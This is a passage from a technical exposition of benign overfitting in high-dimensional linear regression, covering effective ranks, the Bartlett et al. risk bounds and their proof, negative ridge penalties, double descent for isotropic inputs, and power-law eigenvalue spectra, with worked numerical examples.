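where t_j is the tail of training input j. Each product tᵀt_j is about 0.1 with a random sign, so each old residual enters with a weight of about 0.001 instead of 1. A thousand such terms add up to about 0.03σ, which adds about 0.001σ² to the excess risk. For a general tail, tᵀt_j has variance Σλ_i², summed over the tail, and the same calculation gives σ² · n · Σλ_i²/(Σλ_i)².

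The ten head parameters also fit some noise, as they would in any regression on 1,000 examples. This adds about σ² · 10/1,000 to the expected test error, or a little less because of the penalty.

The hidden penalty also shrinks the signal. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ_i, the fit keeps a fraction nλ_i/(nλ_i + s) of the true parameter. This fraction is 1,000/1,100, or 91 per cent, for the strong directions and about 0.1 per cent for the weak ones, so the fit loses almost all of any signal in the weak directions. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) derives the same split between the roles of the head and the tail for norms other than the Euclidean one, with a different penalty on the head.

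### Two effective ranks and a cut-off

The approximation TTᵀ ≈ sI needs a tail with very many directions, none of which dominates. Bartlett and colleagues measure this with two effective ranks. For a cut-off after the k largest eigenvalues,

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²).

If the tail has m equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal m. If the eigenvalues are unequal, r_k is smaller than R_k because it divides the tail's sum by its largest eigenvalue, and R_k is at most r_k². For example, a tail with 100 eigenvalues of 1 and a million of 0.001 sums to 1,100, so r_k is 1,100, while R_k is about 12,000.

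Both ranks appear in the error of the approximation. If the coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian, TTᵀ differs from sI by at most a constant times

s · (n/r_k + √(n/R_k)).

R_k also gives the noise that leaks from the tail into new predictions, since the expression derived above is exactly σ²n/R_k.

The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. In the running example, r_k stays between 101 and 110 for k from 0 to 9, and jumps to 1,000,000 at k = 10, so k* = 10 for any b up to 1,000.

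### The theorem

Bartlett and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The inputs and the labels have mean zero.
2. After one rotates the inputs onto the eigenvectors of Σ and rescales each coordinate to variance 1, the coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian, with a constant σ_x.
3. The noise has variance at least σ² at every input.
4. The noise is sub-Gaussian at every input, with a constant σ_y, and averages zero there. The average label is therefore exactly linear in the input.
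5. With probability 1, the n training inputs stay linearly independent after one deletes their component along any single eigenvector.

Normally distributed data satisfy all five if Σ has more than n nonzero eigenvalues. The number of dimensions can be infinite if the eigenvalues have a finite sum.

The theorem then supplies constants b, c and c_1, all greater than 1, that depend only on σ_x. If k* ≥ n/c_1, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, so overfitting does lasting harm. If k* < n/c_1, then for every δ < 1 with ln(1/δ) < n/c, with probability at least 1 − δ,

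R(θ̂) ≤ c ‖θ*‖² λ_1 max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)} + c ln(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

and the expected excess risk satisfies

E[R(θ̂)] ≥ (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The upper bound goes to zero when three quantities do, and Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if it has this property:

- r_0/n, the total variance of the inputs relative to nλ_1, which limits how much the hidden penalty shrinks the signal;
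- k*/n, the price of estimating the head;
- n/R_{k*}, the noise that leaks out of the tail.

R_k cannot exceed the number of tail directions. The last condition therefore forces p to be much larger than n.

The two conditions on the noise error are both necessary and sufficient. If k*/n or n/R_{k*} stays above some positive number and the noise does not shrink to zero, the excess risk cannot go to zero for any θ*.

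The condition on r_0 has a weaker converse. For every large enough n, every Σ and every length, Bartlett and colleagues construct a θ* of that length for which the excess risk is at least a constant times ‖θ*‖²λ_1, with probability at least 1/4. The construction uses normally distributed inputs and noise of variance ‖θ*‖²λ_1, and it works only if r_0 is at least a constant times n ln(1 + r_0). The sufficient condition requires r_0 to be small compared with n, so the two conditions differ by a logarithmic factor. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, stress that the converse concerns only the worst signal, so a particular θ* may still have low excess risk when the spectrum alone does not guarantee it. They also prove that a sequence that meets the three conditions for one positive b meets them for every positive b.

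The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Bartlett and colleagues group the coordinates into blocks whose eigenvalues add up to at least λ_1 and give all parameters in a block the same value, so each block becomes one unknown that matters for prediction. Label noise hides small changes, so rounding the labels to a precision of about 1/n makes almost no difference to the learner. There are then at most about exp(Cn ln n) possible sets of n rounded labels, for some constant C. If there are many more than n ln n unknowns, the clearly distinct parameter vectors outnumber the label sets, so the learner must fail to distinguish some of them. If the number of unknowns is between n and n ln n, the argument doesn't show this.

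### How the proof works

The noise error is σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. To split this trace into one term per direction, let z_i be the vector of n numbers that holds coordinate i of every training input, after the rotation and rescaling in assumption 2. Then XXᵀ = Σ λ_i z_i z_iᵀ, and the trace equals

Σ λ_i² z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i.

Each term is awkward because z_i also appears inside XXᵀ. Let A_i be XXᵀ without the contribution of direction i. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, turns the term into

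λ_i² z_iᵀA_i⁻²z_i / (1 + λ_i z_iᵀA_i⁻¹z_i)².

Now z_i and A_i are independent, by assumption 2, and A_i has an inverse, by assumption 5.

The next step bounds the eigenvalues of the tail matrix TTᵀ for a general cut-off k. For a fixed unit vector v, vᵀTTᵀv is a weighted sum of many independent terms, so it is close to the tail sum s with high probability by Bernstein's inequality. To cover all v at once, the proof applies this bound to a grid of at most 9ⁿ points on the unit sphere. Because the number of points grows exponentially with n, the probability of failure at each point must be exponentially small, which adds a deviation of order nλ_{k+1}. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/c), all eigenvalues of TTᵀ lie between s/c − cnλ_{k+1} and c(s + nλ_{k+1}). If r_k ≥ bn, s outweighs the nλ_{k+1} terms, and every eigenvalue is within a constant factor of s.

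It remains to add up the terms. For a head direction, dropping the 1 from the denominator can only increase the term, and the factors λ_i² then cancel. The result is of order (n/s²)/(n/s)² = 1/n, so the k head directions together contribute at most order k/n. The matrix A_i still has a few large eigenvalues from the rest of the head, but they affect fewer than k of the n dimensions. For a tail direction, the term is at most of order nλ_i²/s², and these bounds sum to n/R_k.

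For the lower bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a matching estimate of each term. Each estimate holds only with high probability, and a tail may have infinitely many terms, so adding the estimates requires a short lemma. If each of a set of nonnegative random quantities exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, however many there are.

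The signal error takes only a few lines. The matrix I − P removes every combination of the training inputs, so subtracting XᵀX/n from Σ changes nothing in the signal error:

θ*ᵀ(I − P)Σ(I − P)θ* = θ*ᵀ(I − P)(Σ − XᵀX/n)(I − P)θ* ≤ ‖Σ − XᵀX/n‖ ‖θ*‖².

A known bound on the distance between the true covariance and its estimate from n examples then gives the term with r_0. This step is crude because it treats θ* as if it pointed in the direction where the estimate is worst.

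### A sharper bound on the signal error, and negative penalties

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, bound the signal error direction by direction, and they allow an explicit ridge penalty λ on top of the hidden one. Up to constants,

signal error ≲ Σ_{i>k} λ_iθ_i² + ((λ + s)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θ_i²/λ_i,

noise error ≲ σ² (k/n + n Σ_{i>k} λ_i²/(λ + s)²),

where θ_i is the component of θ* along eigenvector i. The bounds hold when all eigenvalues of TTᵀ + λI are within a constant factor of each other, and they don't need independent coordinates as such.

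All signal in the tail counts as error. In the head, the error grows with the total penalty λ + s and falls with the eigenvalue. When λ = 0 and k = k*, the whole bound is at most a constant times ‖θ*‖²s/n, by the definition of the cut-off. The 2020 theorem has √(r_0/n) in the corresponding place. In the running example, with θ* of length 1 in the strong directions, the older bound is a constant times √0.11 = 0.33, and the sharper bound is a constant times (100/1,000)² = 0.01. The true value is close to 0.01.

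Tsigler and Bartlett also prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to constants, for independent coordinates and λ ≥ 0. Their lower bound on the signal error is for an average over random signs of the entries of θ*, so the error for a particular θ* can be smaller.

The bounds depend on the explicit penalty λ and the tail sum s only through λ + s, so the best λ depends on how much penalty the tail already provides.

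If the eigenvalues fall so fast that s is far below nλ_{k+1} at every cut-off, the tail provides too little regularization and a positive penalty is needed instead. This penalty can be tiny. For eigenvalues exp(−i/n^(1/3)), Tsigler and Bartlett show that a penalty of n · exp(−n^(1/3)), which is 0.045 at n = 1,000, makes the error go to zero as n grows.

If s is a large multiple of nλ_{k+1}, a positive λ smaller than s changes the bounds only by constant factors. If the tail is flat and very long, s may shrink the signal too much, and a negative λ cancels part of s. The estimator Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y then no longer interpolates, because its predictions on the training inputs overshoot the labels.

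In the running example, λ = −70 leaves a total penalty of about 30. The fit then keeps 97 per cent of the signal instead of 91, and the signal error falls from 0.0085‖θ*‖² to about 0.0009‖θ*‖². The noise error rises from about 0.009σ² to 0.021σ², because the tail parameters are now three times as large. The total error falls if ‖θ*‖² is more than about 1.5σ². As λ approaches about −94, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ + λI approaches zero and the parameters grow without bound.

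### The running example, and three ways to break it

The theorem does not specify its constants, so it cannot predict the excess risk of a particular problem. A formula from random matrix theory can. Imanov and colleagues state it as follows. Let κ be the positive number that solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n, and let D = Σ λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)².

Then the excess risk is approximately

[κ² Σ λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ)² + σ²D/n] / (1 − D/n).

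The formula is accurate for normally distributed inputs and for others that behave similarly. The interpolator learns directions with eigenvalues well above the threshold κ and does not learn those with eigenvalues well below it. With a long flat tail, κ is close to s/n, and in the running example it is 0.101.

The table gives the formula's results for the running example and three variants, all with n = 1,000. Each variant violates exactly one of the three conditions. The cut-off uses b = 2, and the signal error assumes that θ* has length 1 and lies along directions with eigenvalue 1.

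| Spectrum | r_0/n | k*/n | n/R_{k*} | Noise error | Signal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1, then 10⁶ of 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009σ² | 0.0085 |
| 10 of 1, then 2,000 of 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0σ² | 0.005 |
| 10 of 1, then 10⁶ of 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001σ² | 0.83 |
| 1 of 1, 499 of 0.1, then 10⁶ of 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.57σ² | 0.0005 |

With 2,000 tail directions of eigenvalue 0.05, the tail sum is still 100, but there are only twice as many tail directions as examples. The eigenvalues of TTᵀ now range from about 9 to 290, so the tail does not act much like a uniform penalty. The noise error is as large as the noise variance and about a hundred times the noise error in the running example.

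With a million directions of 0.01, the noise does even less harm than before. But the tail sum is 10,000, and the fit keeps only 1,000/11,000 of the signal, or about 9 per cent. The signal error is 0.83, only slightly better than the error of 1 from predicting zero for every input. A negative penalty of about −9,000 would restore much of the signal.

In the last variant, the tail is harmless and the interpolator preserves almost all of the signal. The problem is the 499 mid-sized eigenvalues, which are too large to belong to a flat tail. The interpolator estimates a parameter for each of them, with about two examples per parameter.

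To call the running example benign, we must first specify how it changes with n. Suppose that the ten strong eigenvalues stay at 1 and that there are n² weak directions, each with eigenvalue 100/n², which matches the original values at n = 1,000. The tail sum stays at 100, all three quantities go to zero, and for large n the excess risk is about (100/n)²‖θ*‖² + 11σ²/n. This is barely higher than the excess risk of ordinary regression on the ten strong coordinates.

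### Fast-decaying eigenvalues plus a little noise in the inputs

Bartlett and colleagues show that the same result holds in a much more ordinary case than ten equal eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. Suppose the eigenvalues of the true inputs fall exponentially, like exp(−k/τ), and measurement error adds independent noise of variance ε to each of p coordinates. The eigenvalues of the measured inputs are then about exp(−k/τ) + ε for k up to p.

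Without the added noise, overfitting is never benign. For eigenvalues exp(−k), the effective rank r_k is about 1.6 at every cut-off. It never reaches bn, so the excess risk stays above a constant times σ².

With the added noise, the covariance is benign exactly when p is much larger than n, and the total added variance εp is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The excess risk is then at most of the order of

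(εp + 1)/n + ln(n/(εp))/n + max{1/n, n/p}.

The middle term reflects the size of the head, since k* is about τ ln(n/(εp)).

Because of the logarithm, almost any amount of noise is enough. For n = 1,000, eigenvalues exp(−k) and a million noisy coordinates, k* is 2 when ε = 0.0001, as in the running example's tail, and still only 26 when ε = 10⁻¹⁴. At ε = 10⁻¹⁴, however, gradient descent would take more than ten billion steps to reach the interpolator, because the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is more than ten billion times the smallest.

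Bartlett and colleagues regard such spectra, constant or slowly falling in a very high but finite number of dimensions, as the generic setting for benign overfitting. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed covariance, benign overfitting requires the eigenvalues to fall at almost exactly one particular rate, which the section on power-law spectra covers.

### How stable the verdict is when the spectrum changes

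In practice nobody knows Σ exactly, and in a neural network it changes during training. Imanov and colleagues ask which changes to Σ preserve benign overfitting. They study v = D/n, which determines the noise error through σ²v/(1 − v).

Their most useful bound is that if Σ′ − Σ has rank k, then v changes by at most 3k/n, however large the change in Σ. Multiplying the ten strong eigenvalues of the running example by a million can therefore move v by at most 0.03, and by the formula above it moves from 0.009 to 0.011. The effect is small because these eigenvalues were already far above the threshold κ, so the interpolator fits their directions both before and after the change. An eigenvalue's influence on v decays exponentially with the distance between its logarithm and that of κ.

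A small change to the eigenvalues can greatly increase the noise error if it involves about n directions near the threshold. Imanov and colleagues start from one eigenvalue of 1 and n² eigenvalues of 1/n², which is benign, and raise n of the small ones to 1/n. Each change is smaller than 1/n, and only one in n of the small eigenvalues changes, yet the noise error now tends to 0.17σ² instead of zero. In the running example, raising 1,000 of the million weak eigenvalues from 0.0001 to 0.1 doubles the tail sum but puts half of it into 1,000 directions, and the noise error rises from 0.009σ² to 0.18σ². Whether an error in Σ matters therefore depends on how many eigenvalues move across or near κ, relative to n, and cannot be judged from the size of the error or the share of eigenvalues it affects.

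These bounds are proved for the formula, which can fail on real data. Imanov and colleagues tested it on 1,797 images of handwritten digits passed through a layer of 3,000 random features, with n = 300. Initially v was about 0.56, so the overfitting was far from benign. Multiplying the five largest eigenvalues by 1,000 barely changed v, as predicted. When they multiplied the twenty largest by 1,000, the formula again predicted no change, but v rose to 0.78 in simulation. They attribute this to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real images, which no theory based on the spectrum alone can capture.

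### Combining inputs and combining data sets

Liu and Xia study models that receive two groups of measurements on the same examples, for instance from two sensors. The two groups may be correlated in any way. If each group's covariance matrix satisfies the three benign conditions, so does the covariance matrix of the combined input.

The total variance of the combined input is the sum of the two separate totals, and its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as either separate one, so its r_0 is at most the sum of the two separate r_0 values. The other conditions take longer to prove.

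No other general rule of this kind exists. Two inputs that each fail the conditions can satisfy them when combined, as in an example by Liu and Xia. The first input has a strong direction but a tail with too few directions of similar size. The second has n³ equal weak directions and no strong one, so it shrinks any signal to nothing. Together they form a spectrum much like that of the running example. In simulations with up to 15,000 examples, the excess risk stayed near 0.20 for the first input and near 1 for the second, but fell below 0.0001 for the combined input.

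Their results also agree with Imanov and colleagues' finding that a small change can spoil a benign spectrum. If the second group is a copy of the first plus noise, the noise can ruin the fit even as its total variance tends to zero, provided that it is spread over a number of directions proportional to n and its total variance is comparable to the tail sum.

The rule for combined inputs applies to the three conditions, not to the excess risk. A problem can be benign without meeting the conditions, and combining such problems can do harm. Liu and Xia build their counterexample inside the logarithmic gap. Let h = √(ln n). The first group has a strong coordinate a with variance 1, and the second has a + u, where u is independent of a and has variance 1/h². The label is a/h − hu. From a alone, the best prediction is a/h, which tends to zero. From a + u alone, the best linear prediction is exactly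 zero, because the two parts of the covariance cancel. Both separate problems are therefore benign, but only because there is almost nothing to learn from either group. With both coordinates, one can recover u and predict the label perfectly. But this signal lies along the difference between the two coordinates, which has a variance of only about 1/(2h²), while the tails sum to about 2hn. The resulting hidden penalty removes almost all of the signal from the fit, and the excess risk stays above 1/2 with probability tending to 1.

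Combining two data sets on related tasks adds examples instead of measurements. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first compute the minimum-norm interpolator of a source data set, then choose the interpolator of the target data set nearest to it. Gradient descent on the target data finds the same solution if it starts at the source solution. Starting near the true parameters reduces the signal error, but the source solution also contains noise from the source labels, so the noise error always rises. The excess risk falls only if the signal error drops by more than the noise error rises.

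The trade-off is favourable in the running example. With 1,000 source examples from the same distribution and the same θ* in the strong directions, the source fit misses 9 per cent of the signal, and the target fit then misses 9 per cent of that remainder. The signal error falls from 0.0085‖θ*‖² to less than 0.0001‖θ*‖², while the noise error rises only from 0.009σ² to about 0.010σ². If the two tasks have different true parameters, the starting point also carries over that difference. Within the strong directions, transfer still reduces the signal error as long as the difference is shorter than θ*.

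## Inputs with equal variance in every direction

The simplest inputs that fail the conditions for benign overfitting are isotropic, with covariance Σ = I, so every direction has variance 1. They lack both the high-variance directions that would carry the signal and the low-variance directions that would absorb the noise.

When inputs have equal variance in every direction, the conditions for benign overfitting contradict each other. All p eigenvalues equal 1, so r_0 and R_0 both equal p. Keeping the signal requires r_0/n to go to zero, so p must be far smaller than n, but hiding the noise requires n/R_{k*} to go to zero, so p must be far larger than n. For isotropic normal inputs, an exact formula for the expected risk shows the trade-off between the error from losing signal and the error from fitting noise.

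### The exact risk

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the formula. For p ≥ n + 2,

E[R(θ̂)] = ‖θ*‖²(1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n − 1).

With Σ = I, the signal error is ‖(I − P)θ*‖², the squared length of the part of θ* outside the span of the training inputs. Isotropic normal inputs span a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace, so the projection P onto it keeps, on average, the same share of a vector's squared length in every direction. The shares for p orthogonal directions add up to the trace of P, which is n, so each share is n/p. The expected signal error is therefore (1 − n/p)‖θ*‖².

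The noise error reduces to σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]. The i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is 1/h_i², where h_i is the distance from x_i to the span of the other n − 1 inputs. Changing label i by 1 with the other labels fixed moves the parameters by at least 1/h_i, so fitting noise takes large parameter changes when the inputs are nearly linearly dependent. The distance h_i is the length of the part of x_i orthogonal to the other inputs, which lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions. Therefore h_i² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and 1/h_i² has mean 1/(p − n − 1). Adding the n entries gives an expected noise error of σ²n/(p − n − 1). If p is n or n + 1, the mean is infinite.

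The table applies this to n = 100. For p < n, the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares, which has no signal error and a noise error of σ²p/(n − p − 1). The last two columns assume ‖θ*‖² = 4σ², so predicting zero for every input has an excess risk of 4σ². The ridge column uses the best penalty, λ = pσ²/‖θ*‖², and a large-sample formula from Hastie and colleagues.

| p | Signal error | Noise error | Total | Total with tuned ridge |
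|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02σ² | 1.02σ² | 0.70σ² |
| 90 | 0 | 10σ² | 10σ² | 1.4σ² |
| 110 | 0.09‖θ*‖² | 11σ² | 11.5σ² | 1.7σ² |
| 200 | 0.5‖θ*‖² | 1.01σ² | 3.0σ² | 2.6σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.9‖θ*‖² | 0.11σ² | 3.7σ² | 3.7σ² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999‖θ*‖² | 0.0001σ² | 4.0σ² | 4.0σ² |

The noise becomes harmless only as the model's predictions on new inputs shrink toward zero. With a million parameters, the interpolator still reproduces all 100 training labels, which have a typical size of 2.2σ, but its predictions on new inputs have a typical size of 0.02σ.

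Ridge regression does little better at that size. If the entries of θ* are independent normal variables, tuned ridge regression has the lowest expected error of any method. Most of the minimum-norm interpolator's loss at large p is therefore unavoidable, because 100 examples contain too little information about a million equally important parameters.

### The peak at p = n and the second descent

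In the table, the total error rises to a peak near p = n and then falls again as the model grows. In double descent, the error falls before rising to such a peak and falling a second time. The first descent is missing from the table because the smallest model already contains the whole signal. The name is recent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon back at least to work by Opper three decades earlier, and shows the curve for both a residual network and a linear model.

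The peak comes from the distances h_i in the formula. At p = n, the other inputs leave each input only one free dimension, so h_i is often tiny and fitting the noise requires huge parameters. The expected error is infinite, although the error on any single data set is finite. Each further parameter adds a free dimension, which lets smaller parameters fit the noise and causes the second descent. Meanwhile, the signal error rises with p.

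The best compromise beyond the peak depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S = ‖θ*‖²/σ². Write γ = p/n. For large n the excess risk is about

σ²[S(1 − 1/γ) + 1/(γ − 1)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives S/γ² = 1/(γ − 1)², so γ = √S/(√S − 1), provided that S > 1. The excess risk at this ratio is σ²(2√S − 1). Predicting zero has excess risk σ²S, so the interpolator improves on it by at most σ²(√S − 1)². With S = 4, the best ratio is γ = 2 and the improvement is σ². If S ≤ 1, the interpolator is worse than predicting zero at every p > n, and its excess risk falls towards σ²S as γ grows.

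The second descent in the table never gets below the error at p = 50. But the rows describe different problems, since θ* has only 50 entries in the p = 50 row. To compare models of different sizes on the same task, Belkin and colleagues fix D inputs that affect the label and let the model use p of them. The omitted inputs act as additional noise, so σ² in the formula becomes σ² plus the squared length of the part of θ* that corresponds to them.

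"Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features" plots a case with D = 100 inputs, n = 40 training examples, ‖θ*‖² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.04, where the model uses a random subset of the inputs. The expected squared error on a new label, noise included, is 1.04 with no inputs, 1.72 with 20, infinite around 40 and 0.67 with all 100. Using all the inputs gives the lowest expected error whenever the signal-to-noise ratio S = ‖θ*‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). Here S is 25 and the threshold is 1.7.

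The result changes if someone knows which inputs matter. Suppose the squared entries of θ* fall as 1/j² and the model adds inputs in order of importance. The formula then gives an error of 0.12 with the 14 most important inputs and 0.67 with all 100. So the second descent is an advantage when many inputs each matter a little and nobody can tell which matter more.

Explicit regularisation removes the peak. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs, tuned ridge regression has lower error than the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio p/n and every S. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation (predicting each example from all the others) gives the same limiting error as the best penalty, without requiring knowledge of S. In the table, tuning cuts the error at p = 110 from 11.5σ² to 1.7σ², but makes almost no difference at p = 1,000.

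### Limits with p/n constant, and other covariances

The exact formula requires normally distributed inputs. Under much weaker assumptions, Hastie and colleagues show that the excess risk tends to ‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) as n and p go to infinity with p/n tending to a constant γ > 1. The input coordinates must be independent with variance 1 and have a finite moment of order slightly above four, so they need not be sub-Gaussian.

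The limit can hold even when the coordinates are dependent. Hastie and colleagues pass normal inputs through one random layer of a neural network and regress on the outputs. The outputs depend on each other, since a few hundred input coordinates may determine thousands of them. For certain activation functions, such as a suitably scaled and shifted absolute value, the outputs are still uncorrelated on average with equal variance. The noise error then has the same limit as before, and so does the signal error when θ* has a random direction.

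For a fixed γ this overfitting is tempered, because the excess risk settles at a positive constant however many examples there are.

Hastie and colleagues also compute the limiting error for unequal eigenvalues that stay between fixed positive bounds. This error depends on the direction of θ*. If θ* is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, the error curve has much the same shape as in the isotropic case. If θ* lies along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the error can keep falling as p grows.

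In one example where the error keeps falling as p grows, d hidden variables determine the label, up to noise. Each of the p inputs is a combination of the hidden variables plus independent measurement error of variance 1. The input covariance has d eigenvalues of 1 + p/d and p − d eigenvalues of 1. With d = 20 and n = 400, the error falls steadily as p grows beyond n and is lowest for the largest models.

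Like the running example, this spectrum has a head of 20 directions and a flat tail. The total variance is 2p and the largest eigenvalue is 1 + p/d, so r_0 stays below 2d = 40 however large p is. Each new input adds variance to the tail, but it also carries information about the same 20 hidden variables and strengthens the head. In the isotropic case, each new input adds a new unknown instead. Hastie and colleagues find that the best ridge penalty for the hidden-variable model shrinks to zero at large p, even with label noise, because the measurement errors already act as a penalty.

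### What harmless noise is worth

In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) study how much fitting noise must increase any interpolator's test error. They compare practical methods with an ideal interpolator, which has the lowest test error of all parameter vectors that fit the labels but can be found only if θ* is known.

For isotropic inputs, the ideal interpolator is the one nearest to θ*, namely θ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. Its excess risk is exactly the noise error of the minimum-norm interpolator, σ²n/(p − n − 1) on average. So no interpolator can fit the noise with less excess risk, and the rest of the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk comes from the signal. Muthukumar and colleagues describe the signal as "bleeding" into the many other features that could explain the same labels.

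Fitting the noise harmlessly has no value on its own, because predicting zero does equally well without any data. It becomes useful when another method recovers the signal. For the case where only a few entries of θ* are nonzero, Muthukumar and colleagues build two-step interpolators that first estimate those entries, then use a minimum-norm solution to fit what is left of the labels.

Suppose that n = 1,000, p = 1,000,000 and an analyst knows which ten inputs carry the signal. Ordinary regression on those ten has an excess risk of about 0.01σ², and fitting the residuals with the other inputs adds about 0.001σ². The combined model interpolates every label with an excess risk of about 0.011σ², whereas the plain minimum-norm interpolator would lose 99.9 per cent of the signal. The analyst cannot identify the ten inputs from the isotropic spectrum and must know them some other way. Muthukumar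 and colleagues note that with so many more parameters than examples, the signal can be recovered only if it is sparse, even without noise.

### Enlarging the minimum-norm solution

If the minimum-norm interpolator shrinks the signal too much, multiplying the interpolator by a constant c > 1 might help. In *Shrinkage to Infinity*, Freeman (2025) proves that this lowers the test error for some spectra with unequal eigenvalues, and calls the effect the inflation property.

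The excess risk of cθ̂ is a quadratic function of c, with its minimum at

c_opt = E[θ̂ᵀΣθ*]/E[θ̂ᵀΣθ̂].

For isotropic inputs, the numerator of c_opt is ‖θ*‖²n/p, and the denominator is the same quantity plus the noise error. c_opt is therefore exactly 1 without noise and below 1 with noise, so scaling the solution up increases the error. The part of θ* that the fit keeps is orthogonal to the part it misses, so lengthening the kept part cannot make up for the missing part.

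When the eigenvalues differ, the two parts can be correlated in their effect on new inputs, and the kept part can then stand in for some of the missing one. Freeman's basic theorem assumes that:

- the inputs are normal, and p/n goes to infinity;
- r_0 is at least 32n, and the smallest eigenvalue is not extremely small;
- the signal lies mostly along strong directions, in the sense that θ*ᵀΣ²θ*/θ*ᵀΣθ* exceeds (1 + σ²_max/θ*ᵀΣθ*) · tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), where σ²_max is an upper bound on the noise variance.

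The left side of the last condition is the average eigenvalue along the signal, and tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ) is its value for a signal spread evenly over all directions. In the isotropic case both equal 1, so the condition fails if there is any noise. The requirement on r_0 is the reverse of the one for benign overfitting. Under this requirement, the fit keeps only a small part of the signal, roughly nλ_i/tr(Σ) of it along direction i.

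The gain in this theorem may vanish as n grows. To reduce the error by a constant factor, Freeman also needs r_0 to be a large but constant multiple of n, much of the signal to lie along directions whose eigenvalues are close to the largest, and the noise to be small compared with R_0/n.

One of the failing spectra from the last section has ten eigenvalues of 1 and a million of 0.01. Its r_0 is about 10n, which is smaller than the theorem assumes, but the approximate risk formula still applies. Multiplying the solution by 10 reduces the signal error from 0.83‖θ*‖² to 0.10‖θ*‖² and raises the noise error from 0.001σ² to 0.11σ². The rescaled model's predictions on the training inputs are ten times the labels, so it no longer interpolates and is not an example of benign overfitting.

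In practice, c has to be estimated from data. Freeman holds out a small part of the sample and picks the c for which the scaled predictions best match the held-out labels. Freeman fits a separate minimum-norm interpolator to each of many subsets of the remaining data and adds them up, which makes the estimate of c more reliable.

A negative ridge penalty has a similar purpose, but it enlarges the fit most along the directions in which the training inputs vary least, whereas inflation enlarges it equally in all directions. Neither is always better. In Freeman's test on a real data set with 2,000 constructed features, inflation had a slightly lower error than the best negative penalty, and both beat the plain interpolator. On gene-expression data, negative ridge regression sometimes did better than inflation. Inflation also helped in simulations with exponential and other non-normal inputs,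 which the proofs do not cover. It did not help on another data set, for which earlier work had found a positive ridge penalty to be best.

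## Eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank

In the benign cases so far, the tail lengthens as the number of training examples n grows. In classical statistics, the input distribution usually stays the same and only n increases. The standard model has infinitely many directions with eigenvalues λ_k = k^(−α), where α > 1 so that their sum is finite. With this spectrum, the noise error of the minimum-norm interpolator settles near (α − 1)σ² as n grows, rather than going to zero. The usual remedy is to stop gradient descent before it fits every label.

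### Why more data does not help

For α = 2, the eigenvalues after the k-th sum to about 1/k, and the largest of them is about 1/k². Their ratio, r_k, is therefore about k; at k = 1,000 it is 1,001.5. The cut-off k*, the first k at which r_k reaches bn, is about bn, which is more than the number of examples. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues then gives an expected excess risk of at least σ²/c for every n. For other values of α above 1, r_k is about k/(α − 1), so k*/n stays near b(α − 1).

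The running example avoids this because it has a wide gap between its ten strong eigenvalues and its weak ones, which a power law lacks. For α = 2, the threshold κ from the risk formula is about (π/2n)², the size of the eigenvalue with rank 0.64n. The eigenvalues within a factor of two of κ have ranks between about 0.45n and 0.90n. So for any n, there are almost half as many directions in this range as examples, and they are too strong to absorb noise harmlessly and too weak to estimate well. More data lowers the threshold, but the spectrum around it looks the same.

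### The one rate of decay that is benign

Bartlett and colleagues locate the boundary exactly for spectra of the form λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k+1). They are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α < 1, or if α = 1 and β ≤ 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, so r_0 is infinite and the condition on the signal fails. If α > 1, r_k grows only in proportion to k and the condition on k* fails. In the remaining case,

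r_k ≈ k ln k/(β − 1) and R_k ≈ k ln²k/(β − 1)².

The extra factor ln k makes the overfitting benign, but only barely, because k*/n and n/R_{k*} both fall like 1/ln n. For β = 2, the risk formula gives a noise error of about 0.18σ² with 1,000 examples and 0.08σ² with a million. Reaching 0.01σ² would take about 10⁴⁵ examples, compared with 1,000 in the running example.

No other fixed spectrum does much better, for a reason that appears in the appendix of the same paper. If direction k + 1 moves from the tail to the head, the tail keeps a fraction 1 − 1/r_k of its variance. The variance left in the tail must go to zero as k grows, because the eigenvalues have a finite sum. The product of all these fractions is therefore zero, which requires

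1/r_0 + 1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … = ∞.

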